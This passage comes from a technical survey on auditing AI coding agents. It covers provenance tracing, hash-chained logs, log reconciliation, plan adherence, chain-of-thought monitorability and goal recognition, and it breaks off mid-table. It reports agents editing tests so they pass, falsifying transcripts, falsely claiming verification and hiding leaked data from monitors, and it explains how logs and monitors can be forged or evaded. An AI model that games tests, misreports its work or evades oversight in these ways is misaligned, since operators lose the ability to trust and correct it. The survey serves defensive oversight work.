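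AgentSight then passes the linked events to a second language model for review. In one of three case studies, a web page contained hidden instructions that led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the reviewing model flagged them as inconsistent with the agent's task. The system slowed three coding workflows by 2.9% on average. Zheng and colleagues do not measure how often AgentSight links events incorrectly.

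*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two situations in which time windows and process ancestry fail to link an effect to its cause. An agent can add a job to the operating system's scheduler, which runs it an hour later. By then the time window has closed, and AgentSight does not follow the new process because it descends from the scheduler. An agent can also write an instruction into a file that a different agent session reads the next day. In both cases, a file is the only connection between the cause and the effect.

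AgentLoupe addresses this by attaching a label to the file. It gives each exchange with the model an identifier and records that identifier in the kernel as a label on the process that acts on the reply. Child processes inherit the label. Files and network connections receive it when a labelled process writes to them, and any process that later opens a labelled file receives it too. In tests of the two situations, AgentLoupe traced the later action to the original exchange. It slowed three workloads by 4.5% to 8%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same machine.

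A program that opens a labelled file gets the label even if nothing in the file affected what it did next, so a label shows contact but not cause. On a busy machine, labels could spread to many unrelated processes. AgentLoupe limits this spread by starting a new label with each new prompt and keeping only a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how many links are false or missing. Operators who control the harness have a simpler option for ordinary tool calls. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends giving each action an identifier and passing it into the process that carries out the action, so that both records contain the same identifier.

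Even a correct link leads only to a message, which may not give the real reason for the action.

### Protecting the record

An independent record is useful only if the agent can't rewrite it, and many agents can rewrite their own trajectories. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that an operating system's kernel writes its audit trail, whereas an agent's transcript is usually a file that the agent's own tools can modify. All three command-line agents it tested accepted a forged entry as a genuine user message when they resumed a session. Agents have also used this kind of access outside tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from a July 2026 incident.

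The first protection is to store the record where the agent's credentials don't reach, such as on another machine under another account. That store should be append-only. The operator can then link the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. Each entry's code depends on the entry and on the code before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry, $h_i$ is its code, $H$ is the hash function and $h_0$ is an agreed starting value. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, built a log on this principle in 1998.

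Here is the chain for a run in which the agent changes the failing test, runs it and changes it back. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two texts with the same code. To make the arithmetic easy to follow, let a number stand for each entry's text, let $H(h, e)$ be the last three digits of $31h + e$, and let $h_0 = 7$.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Code |
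|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Change the test's expected value from 2 to 3 | 412 | 31 × 7 + 412 = 629 | 629 |
| 2. Run the test: it passes | 275 | 31 × 629 + 275 = 19,774 | 774 |
| 3. Change the expected value back to 2 | 638 | 31 × 774 + 638 = 24,632 | 632 |

The operator sends the last code, 632, and the number of entries, 3, to a separate machine. Suppose someone later replaces entry 1 with "Repair the counting rule", which has the number 531. Anyone who recalculates the first code will see the change, because they get 748 and the log contains 629. A more careful forger would also replace all three codes with recalculated ones, 748, 463 and 991. That chain is consistent, so a checker can detect the forgery only by comparing its last code, 991, with the 632 on the separate machine.

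The forger could also delete entry 3. The remaining codes, 629 and 774, would still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), whose audit log has this structure, therefore checks the log against a final code and an entry count stored elsewhere.

A secret key makes forgery harder, because nobody can calculate valid codes without it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a log with a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, including deleting, reordering and forging entries, and detected all 500 attempts. The forger in these tests did not have the key, but an intruder on a real machine might find it. To limit the damage, Schneier and Kelsey had the logging machine replace its key after every entry and destroy the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine then gets only the current key, which is no use for forging earlier entries.

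A chained log can also allow operators to delete personal data, which the previous section described as difficult with append-only logs. *aiAuthZ* (2026) calculates its codes from a hash of the sensitive content and stores the content separately in encrypted form. The operator can erase the content after the retention period and still verify the chain.

### What a valid chain leaves open

Suppose the harness wrote "Repair the counting rule" as entry 1 during the run. The codes are again 748, 463 and 991, but this time the operator's separate machine also receives 991, and every check passes. If the harness never logged the change to the test, the chain has two entries, with the codes 492 and 890, and it also passes. A chain can show that nobody has changed the entries since they were written, but not that they were true or that none were missing. Schneier and Kelsey made the same point about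 an intruder, who can write anything into the log after taking over the machine. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a chained log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to a coding harness's log, then made the harness write false logs in 28 runs, leaving out a model's reply in half and inventing a sentence in the other half. The chain verified every time. The paper also found unplanned gaps in logs from SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several calls at once, or a call with an argument SWE-agent could not accept, SWE-agent refused the reply and logged neither the reply nor the refusal. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and the resulting logs looked complete.

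Careful reading doesn't make up for the lack of an independent record. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and asked readers whether each log had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

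Checking the log against a second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, along with the processes and file changes on the machine, and compared this ledger with the harness's log in both directions. Using rules they had set before the runs, they found 64 of 66 alterations. The comparison raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, but it showed that 15 of them were missing real tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. The ledger needed about as much space as the logs it checked, although the researchers' own version took 2.8 times as much space because two harnesses rewrote their entire log at every step.

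### How to reconcile two records

An operator can make the same comparison between any two records, as long as the agent and its harness can't write to one of them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates how to judge the results, using the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The following procedure combines the two works.

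1. **Fix the claim before opening the logs.** State the rule, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each one. Zhao narrows the firm's statement to emails with attachments sent outside the firm in March, each of which needs a prior approval that names the recipient and the file.
2. **Check each record separately.** Verify the chains against the codes stored elsewhere, and find out whether either recorder stopped or lost data during the period.
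3. **Write down the exceptions.** Some log entries have no counterpart for innocent reasons, such as an error message that the harness itself composed. When Dai and colleagues used only the exceptions they had named in advance for one set of logs, they wrongly flagged 37 of 115 originals. After they extended the list, they flagged one. An operator should expect a similar period of adjustment, and should then fix the list before using it on a disputed run.
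4. **Pair the entries one to one.** Use a shared identifier if there is one, and otherwise the time, process and arguments. Dai and colleagues asked a model that knew their rules to forge entries, and it succeeded 35 times by repeating a genuine sentence from the log. Once each outside event could match only one log entry, all 50 further attempts failed.
5. **Compare in both directions.** Look for outside events with no log entry, then for log entries with no outside event, and finally for differences within each pair.

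Most mismatches have several possible causes, and some are innocent:

| Mismatch | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| An outside event has no log entry | The harness omitted it; a script did it; another person or program used the same account | Which process or client was responsible |
| A log entry has no outside event | The entry is false; the harness blocked the action; the action took place where the recorder does not reach | Refusals, recorder failures and the recorder's scope |
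| Both exist but differ | Someone changed the entry; the harness modified the command before running it; one recorder shortened or redacted the text | The harness's settings and the original request |
| Both agree, but there is no approval | Nobody approved the action; the approval log is incomplete | Whether the approval log covers the whole period |

In Zhao's example, the mail gateway logged four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log contained only three. The agent may have sent the fourth, but a person could have used the same account, so the operator can't yet call it a violation. For another email, the approval log for that hour was lost. Zhao classes this email as undecidable too, because an approval may have existed, and treats the lost log as a separate failing. A different email appeared in both the agent's log and the gateway's, and the complete approval log had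 no approval for it. The user had clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the rule required an approval from the authorisation server. That email alone disproves the firm's claim about March.

Agreement between the records is also weaker evidence if both got their information from the same place. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the log matched the record of model traffic exactly. The change was detectable only because the ledger also held the exit code from the test process itself, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

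Proving that an agent never did something takes more than finding no mismatch between its log and an independent record. Zhao shows that if an agent could break a rule without changing any independent record, no sound method can confirm that it kept the rule. An operator who has only the trajectory can therefore show that the agent edited a test, if the trajectory contains the edit, but cannot show that it never did. To support the claim that the agent never edited a test, the operator needs a recorder that logs every change to the test files, and evidence that the recorder was working for the entire run.

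## Reading the plans and reasoning an agent states

A log that matches an outside record shows what an agent did. To learn what the agent was trying to do, an operator can start by reading a plan the agent submitted for approval, a task list it updated as it worked, or its chain of thought.

Some harnesses make the agent submit a plan and wait for a person to approve it before starting work. For the failing test, the plan might be to read the function and its test, correct the counting rule, and run the test again. Unless the harness compares each tool call with the approved plan, the agent can still edit the test instead.

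A task list, such as the one Codex keeps with its planning tool, gives the operator a running account of the work, but the agent can rewrite it at any time. If the agent edits the test instead of correcting the counting rule, then changes the item "correct the counting rule" to "make the test pass", the final list will match what the agent did and won't show the original plan. The log therefore needs to record every version of the list and when it was written.

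The chain of thought is usually the most detailed of these statements, but operators of commercial models often get only a summary, an encrypted block that they can't read, or nothing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says developers withhold the full text because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. A few outsiders get more, such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which received raw chains of thought from several developers under agreed terms. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own machines can read everything it writes.

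Even the summaries can be missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found up to 80% of reasoning summaries absent on long simulated cyberattack runs. AISI also found that Astra's raw reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models and had more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

### Whether agents follow their plans

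In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write a plan for each task and then carry it out in an ordinary agent loop. A program matched the planned steps to the agent's actions. A run passed only if every step the program could score happened in the planned order, although the agent could take other actions in between.

Between 12% and 45% of runs passed on three benchmarks covering household tasks in a simulated home, web browsing and program repair, depending on the model and the benchmark. On a fourth benchmark, also of web tasks, 42% to 68% passed. The models kept to longer plans less often. In the simulated home, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven.

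Part of that decline comes from the strict rule. If an agent has an 85% chance of carrying out each step in order, independently of the others, it will complete a five-step plan 44% of the time ($0.85^5$) and a ten-step plan 20% of the time ($0.85^{10}$), even though it is equally reliable at each step. In the first web benchmark, the drop between plans of four or five steps and plans of six or seven is about what we would expect from this arithmetic. In the simulated home, two of the three models fell much further, so those models probably lost track of longer plans.

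The percentages are also rough, because people disagree about what counts as following a plan. On 100 runs, the program's agreement with two human readers was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two readers agreed with each other about as much, at 0.35. The models were fairly small, and stronger ones may follow their plans more often.

A harness can enforce the plan rather than rely on the agent to follow it. Oota and colleagues built harnesses whose code hands out the planned steps in order, so the plan reliably predicts what the agent will attempt, though not what it will finish. With plans split into sub-goals, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 81% of its planned steps in the simulated home within the allowed budget, but finished the whole plan on only 37% of tasks.

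When an agent does follow a plan, the plan may not be the reason. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four older models. Here the instructions supplied the plan: find the fault, reproduce it with a new test, patch the program, and validate the patch. The researchers scored each run with

$$PC = (c \cdot o \cdot f)^{1/3}.$$

$c$ is the share of planned phases that the agent performed. $o$ is the size of the largest set of phases that the agent first reached in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases. $f$ is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that the agent planned or performed, so unplanned phases lower it. An agent that finds the fault, patches it and submits has $c = 2/4$, $o = 2/4$ and $f = 1$, for a score of 0.63.

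When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the instructions, two of the models still went through most of the same phases. One of them, Devstral-small, also kept reproducing the fault before patching it when a reordered plan put patching first. These models had evidently learned a routine in training that happened to resemble the standard plan. To show that a plan guided an agent, an operator would need to know what the agent does without one.

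All four models repaired more faults with the plan than without it, and even more when the harness repeated it every five steps. This fits the explanation that a plan loses influence as the conversation grows, and repeating the plan is an easy remedy for operators.

### Sensible revision and unannounced departure

A low score does not necessarily mean bad work. In Liu and colleagues' runs, GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction step on easy faults, where the description already pointed to the problem, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Some faults were repaired only without the plan, because a model following the plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept trying to pass it.

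Several systems therefore try to sort departures by cause. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) has a language model review each unexpected tool call. Its harmless categories include a legitimate extra step and a step the agent skipped because it already had the information. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) adds a category for agents with something to hide. In the game Werewolf, a player on the werewolves' side may vote against a teammate to look innocent. The vote looks like a mistake given the player's own beliefs, but it serves the player's goal.

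An agent's departures from its plan are most worrying for an operator when the agent conceals them. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes a pattern in which an agent plans to verify its data, obtains the data, gives its final answer without verifying the data, and then claims to have verified it.

To tell a revision from a departure of this kind, an operator can check whether the log shows a new result that gave the agent a reason to change its plan, and whether the agent stated the change before acting on it. Suppose the agent plans to correct the counting rule, then reads a newer specification that makes the test's expected value wrong. If it adds "correct the expected value" to its task list and then edits the test, that is a sensible revision, although the person who approved the first plan has not approved this one. If it edits the test right after a failed repair without updating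 the task list, the operator should treat the edit as an unannounced departure, whatever the motive.

Full adherence to a plan can also conceal disagreements in systems where one model plans and another acts. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared the two models' beliefs about the current state, such as what was on the screen, and found at least one disagreement in 82.9% of the runs in which the actor followed every sub-goal. An operator who reads the planner's account of such a run may misunderstand the situation the actor was working in.

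### Faithfulness and monitorability

A plan describes future actions, so an operator can check it against the log. A chain of thought also contains reasons, which the operator can't confirm directly from the log. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the causes of what the model did, and monitorable for a given property if a reader can use it to predict that property, such as whether the model cheated.

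Suppose an agent special-cases the failing test because it found a comment in the code suggesting the trick, but its chain of thought reads, "The specification treats this range as an exception, so I'll return 2 here." The text is unfaithful because the reason it gives is false, yet anyone who reads it can predict the special case. If the chain of thought instead read, "Same approach as last time", and that was the agent's actual reason, the text would be faithful, but a reader who didn't know what happened last time couldn't use it to predict what the agent would do.

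Monitorability therefore depends on what the reader wants to do as well as on the model. An unfaithful text may be enough for an operator who only wants to catch special-casing, but preventing it requires knowing the real cause, which in this example is the comment.

Davies and Bearman list three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each with its own test:

| What goes wrong | How researchers test for it |
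|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification | Add a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the text mentions it |
| Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Alter or remove parts of the text, and see whether performance changes as expected |
| The model hides information in its choice of words | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and see whether performance drops |

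There is good evidence that the reasoning a model writes influences what it does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the situation from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the model had chosen a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the action that went with the inserted reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, depending on how much of the reasoning the experimenters used. The action that went with the actual situation got 13% to 17%. This does not show that the written reasoning contained every cause of the model's choice.

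Other evidence suggests that a model can have a plan it has not written down. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a small model solve simple mazes. They trained separate programs to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and recovered plans several moves long. They recovered longer plans from activations before the model wrote any reasoning than from those afterwards. Mazes are far simpler than coding tasks, though, and operators of commercial models have no access to activations.

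### OpenAI's evaluations of December 2025

The most extensive measurements of monitorability are in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduced 13 evaluations with 24 task environments. In each, a second model acts as the monitor and answers a question about what the first model did. The evaluations are of three types:

- **Intervention.** The experimenters change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and establish that the change affects the model's answers. The monitor has to recognise that influence from the reasoning.
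- **Process.** The task has only a few valid solutions, for example a problem that requires one of certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome property.** The experimenters can measure some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains that intervention tests count only outcomes that would not have occurred without the intervention. They therefore miss hints that the model considered seriously but that did not change its answer.

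The score, which OpenAI calls g-mean², is the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. If 100 of 200 runs special-case a test, and the monitor flags 80 of those and wrongly flags 10 of the other 100, it scores $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. A monitor that flags every run scores 0, because its true negative rate is 0, and one that flips a coin for each run scores about 0.25.

OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Extra thinking time also helped the monitor more when it could read the reasoning. But monitorability was very low in a test of whether models bend their answers to please the user.

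Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI could get more reasoning from a model after it had finished by asking a follow-up question, such as whether the model had used a hint. This helped the monitor less when it saw only the model's answer, so the method is weaker for operators who don't receive the reasoning.

Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, did little harm to monitorability overall. Across two large training runs, monitorability rose on average in the early steps and then stayed roughly level. But on some tasks that the models could solve with less reasoning, such as questions with a hint that gave away the answer, the reasoning text got shorter during training and monitorability fell.

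To study scale, OpenAI trained a family of models, with the largest using up to about 100 times as much computing power in initial training as the smallest. At equal ability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was usually easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. Choosing the smaller model requires more computation and sacrifices a little capability. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax." The company trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the pattern.

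### Evidence since then

Nine months later, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability on the same suite of evaluations. GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing, so it narrowed when OpenAI compared texts of equal length.

Two kinds of task remained harder to monitor even then. On a set of health questions, the experimenters' intervention shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. On impossible coding tasks, Astra's wording made some cheating harder to spot. It often described a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, whereas Sol had more openly described it as bypassing the constraint.

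Astra's actions, by contrast, were easier to monitor than Sol's. This was partly a real improvement, since Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hint or opinion that had influenced them. But part of the difference only reflected where the models put confidential figures they leaked in a test. Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol hid them in places such as image captions. A monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions still generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

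One probable reason for the shorter reasoning is that Astra needs it less. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to hide its intentions, but not on tasks it could solve only by reasoning in writing.

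The trend at other companies is less clear. Davies and Bearman reviewed disclosures up to mid-October 2026. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, but found its reasoning legible and saw no spontaneous obfuscation. Anthropic raised concerns about its most powerful models, although its own audits found less unfaithful reasoning in newer ones. The companies use different tests, so nobody can rank their models by these reports.

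Developers also watch controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also disguise it. Astra follows such instructions much better than earlier models. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability depended on the kind of instruction and the evaluation. A rise in controllability is therefore a warning sign, but it does not show how much monitorability a model has lost.

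### How far to rely on stated reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argued for monitoring the reasoning that models write out, calling it a "new and fragile opportunity". The best reason to read this reasoning is that the same actions often fit several intentions. If a model does badly on a test of its abilities, its actions may look the same whether it failed on purpose or could not do better. OpenAI adds that developers generally do not penalise models for what they write while reasoning, and that training favours text that helps the model reach a good answer. Such text should therefore contain much of what matters.

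The first part of that argument depends on how developers train. If they reward or punish the reasoning, a model may learn to hide a bad intention instead of dropping it. OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought while training some of its models, and concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely agrees, judging that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the additional concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

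Astra weakens the second part, because a model may never write text it does not need. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical commentary, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be inadequate for what developers now use it for. Astra still needs written reasoning for hard tasks, and reading that reasoning still adds information beyond what its actions show. But the set of tasks that need written reasoning is shrinking, and a harmful action can be simple, so it may not need any.

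For most operators, access is the more immediate problem. OpenAI's monitors read the raw reasoning, so the scores above do not apply to an operator who reads summaries, some of which may be missing. Operators of open-weight models can compute the score for their own models. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the suite's datasets and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Other operators should treat the reasoning they receive as leads to check against the action log, and keep enough of the log to do so.

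### What an operator may conclude

An operator may conclude from a stated plan that the agent proposed those steps at that time. The plan is better evidence of what the agent then did if it names particular files or commands and if the harness enforces it, but it never proves that a step took place. An incriminating statement deserves more weight than an innocent one, because an agent that means to cheat may write either, while an honest agent will seldom write "I'll change the expected value so that the test passes." Even an incriminating statement still needs checking against the log. In OpenAI's tests, the monitor wrongly flagged some of Sol's honest runs because the model had tried a hack and then reversed it.

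**From silence**, an operator may conclude very little until they know why the text is missing. The provider may have withheld it, the summary may have failed to arrive, or the model may have written nothing. If the full text is available and does not mention cheating, the value of that silence depends on how often the model mentions cheating when it does cheat. Suppose an agent special-cases tests in 5% of runs, and never mentions special-casing in the others. If it admits the special case in 60% of the runs where it occurs, the chance that a silent run contains one is

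$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.4}{0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95} \approx 2\%.$$

If it admits only 10% of them, the chance is 4.5%, and the silence has told the operator almost nothing.

If an agent's stated plan or reasoning contradicts its actions, an operator may conclude that the text is not a reliable account of that step. The operator can establish what happened from the log, provided that it agrees with an outside record. The reason for the contradiction is harder to determine, because the harness may have modified the command, a new result may have led the agent to change its plan, or the agent may have made a mistake. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses the term "action mismatch" for an action that does not fit the reasoning just before it, and its examples include misused tools, imagined progress and substituted actions. An operator should not call a mismatch deception without evidence that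 the agent had the correct information when it wrote the text. If an agent plans to run a test, never runs it and then reports that it passed, the operator can show from a complete log that the report is false, even if the motive remains unknown.

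## Inferring the goal of a single run from its actions

When an agent states no plan and its provider withholds its reasoning, an operator can still look for the goal that best explains the actions in the log. Researchers call this goal recognition. It requires a model of the actions available to the agent, the run's starting state, a list of candidate goals, and the observed actions, which may be incomplete. The result is a ranking of the goals or a probability for each. A related task, plan recognition, also infers the steps the observer did not see.

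Most methods for inferring goals from actions predate language-model agents. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes their use in dialogue systems, tutoring software and military security, where the observed "agent" was often a person.

### From plan libraries to planners

*Generalized Plan Recognition* (Kautz and Allen, 1986) uses a library of known plans that breaks each top-level action, such as "repair the program", into steps. *Dialogue Systems* (Barzilay, 2004) summarises the method as finding the smallest set of top-level actions that explains everything observed. If a log contains a test run and an edit to the program, "repair the program" explains both, so the recogniser selects it over two unrelated activities. But someone has to write the library, and the recogniser can't identify a plan that is missing from it. A coding agent can combine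 shell commands in too many ways for anyone to list.

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The planner needs only a description of what each action requires and what it changes. A goal remains a candidate if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the order they occurred. In the paper's example, where an optimal plan is a shortest route, an agent starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. At least one shortest route to I and one to K contain both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the observer rules out C.

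This test is too strict for real agents because one wasted step can eliminate the true goal. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) illustrates the problem with an agent that moves across a grid towards one of six destinations without taking a shortest path to any of them. The 2009 method would reject all six. The 2010 method instead gives each goal a probability.

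### The cost-difference formula

For each goal $G$, the planner solves two problems. Let $O$ be the sequence of observed actions, $c(G, O)$ the cost of the cheapest plan for $G$ that contains them in order, and $c(G, \bar{O})$ the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. A plan counts as not containing them if it lacks even one. The cost difference is

$$D = c(G, O) - c(G, \bar{O}).$$

If $D$ is positive, the observed actions are a detour on the way to $G$, and if it is negative, avoiding them would have required a detour.

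The next step is to assume that an agent is less likely to follow a plan the more it costs, and that the probability falls exponentially:

$$P(O \mid G) = a\,e^{-b\,c(G, O)}, \qquad P(\bar{O} \mid G) = a\,e^{-b\,c(G, \bar{O})}.$$

The positive constant $b$ expresses how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans, and $a$ makes the two probabilities add up to 1. Dividing one equation by the other gives a ratio of $e^{-bD}$, and since the two probabilities add up to 1,

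$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{bD}}.$$

When $D$ is 0 this equals one half. Bayes' rule then combines it with the prior $P(G)$, which is how likely the goal was before anyone looked at the log:

$$P(G \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(O \mid G')\,P(G')}.$$

The derivation uses the optimal plan of each kind to represent all the others. Ramírez and Geffner point out that if a goal has four equally good plans and only one contains the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of one half, although one quarter would be more natural. The approximation is accurate when one plan is much better than the rest, but this is rarely true in coding, where an agent can open or edit a file in several equally easy ways.

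### The failing test as a calculation

Three candidate goals for the agent with the failing test are repairing the program, altering the test, and refactoring, which means tidying the code without changing what it does. So far the agent has run the failing test, listed the test folder and opened the test file. The plans below are invented, and each tool call counts as one step.

- **Repairing** takes 4 calls: run the failing test, open the program, edit it and rerun the test. Listing the folder and opening the test file add 2.
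- **Altering the test** takes 6 calls: run the test to see what the program returns, list the folder, open the test file, search the project for uses of the function in case other tests check the same result, edit the expected value and rerun the test. Each call tells the agent what it needs for the next. To skip one of the three observed actions, the agent would have to write, run and check a script instead, for a total of 8.
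- **Refactoring** takes 4 calls: search the project for uses of the function, open the program, edit it and run the full set of tests. The three observed actions are all extra.

With $b = 1$, the formula gives:

| Goal | Cost with the observed actions | Cost without | D | Likelihood | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the program | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| Alter the test | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
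| Refactor | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The actions are about 7 times as likely if the agent's goal is to alter the test as if its goal is to repair the program. But repairing the program has a prior probability 8 times as high, so the two goals end up almost equally likely.

Suppose the agent now searches the project for uses of the function. The plans for altering the test and for refactoring already include this search, so their cost differences stay the same. The search is a further detour for repairing, so $D$ for that goal rises to 3. After this harmless search, altering the test becomes the leading explanation, with a posterior of 0.67, compared with 0.29 for repairing and 0.04 for refactoring.

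An operator should be wary of this result because it depends on the settings as much as on the actions. After the first three actions, the posterior for altering the test is 0.24 if $b$ is 0.5 and 0.87 if $b$ is 2. The result also depends on the plan assumed for each goal. Honest agents often read a test before repairing the program, as the agent in the auth.ts example did. If the repair plan also needed the folder listing and the test file, and skipping them were just as costly, $D$ for repairing would be −2 and its posterior would be 0.88 instead of 0.51. The prior of 0.8 is also a guess, unless the operator has records of what this agent did on similar tasks.

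### Landmarks

Ramírez and Geffner tested their formula on six simulated domains. In one, a hacker might be trying to break into servers, vandalise them or steal information, with about 15 possible goals in all. With a planner that always finds an optimal plan and only 10% of the actions visible, the true goal always ranked first or tied for first, with an average of 1.8 goals in first place. With half of the actions visible, it was the only goal in first place. The simulated hacker was also following a planner's plan, so the test could not show how well the method works on an agent that chooses its actions in some other way.

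The method is also slow, because the planner has to solve two problems for every goal. In a domain where the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, the exact planner took between 20 and 35 minutes per case on the computers of the time. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but the true goal was among the goals rated most likely in at most 73% of cases.

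Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, avoid these repeated calls by using landmarks. A landmark is a fact that must become true, or an action that the agent must take, at some point in every plan for a goal. A program extracts the landmarks of each goal once. If $L(G)$ is the set of landmarks for goal $G$, the simplest score is the share the agent has already reached:

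$$\text{score}(G) = \frac{\text{landmarks in } L(G) \text{ reached so far}}{\text{all landmarks in } L(G)}.$$

Some landmarks are more informative than others. Pereira and colleagues give an example with the words RED, BED and SAD. Putting block E on block D is necessary for both RED and BED, so it doesn't help distinguish them, but picking up block R is a step only towards RED. Their second method therefore gives more weight to landmarks that few goals share.

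For the failing test, suppose each goal has three landmarks:

| Goal | Landmarks |
|---|---|
| Repair the program | Program opened; program changed; failing test passes |
| Alter the test | Test file opened; test file changed; failing test passes |
| Refactor | Program opened; program changed; full set of tests run |

If the agent has opened both files and changed neither, every goal scores one third. If the weight of each landmark is divided by the number of goals that share it, opening the test file counts 1 and opening the program counts one half. Altering the test then scores $1/2.5 = 0.40$, repairing $0.5/1.5 = 0.33$ and refactoring $0.5/2 = 0.25$. The score does not include priors, so it ranks altering the test, a rare shortcut, above an ordinary repair when the agent has only read two files.

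The landmarks in this example are facts about files, not particular commands. This suits coding agents, which can do almost anything in several ways from a command line, so few commands are unavoidable. If boundary recording shows that the test file changed, the agent has reached that landmark, whether it used an editor or a script.

### Language models as goal recognisers

Methods that use planners or landmarks need a formal description of every action. An operator could avoid writing one by giving a language model the log and asking what the agent was trying to do. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works without examples or special training in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*. They gave four models a description of the possible actions, the starting state, the candidate goals and some of the agent's actions. Each model had to give every goal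 a probability, name the most likely goal or goals, and then explain its choice.

The problems came from four standard planning domains and averaged about 14 candidate goals each. There were 429 problems at each of four levels of partial visibility and 163 with every action visible. An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was among those the model named. Precision also penalised naming several goals, so an answer with four goals that included the true one earned a quarter of a point.

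| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions visible | Accuracy, all visible | Precision, 10% visible | Precision, all visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
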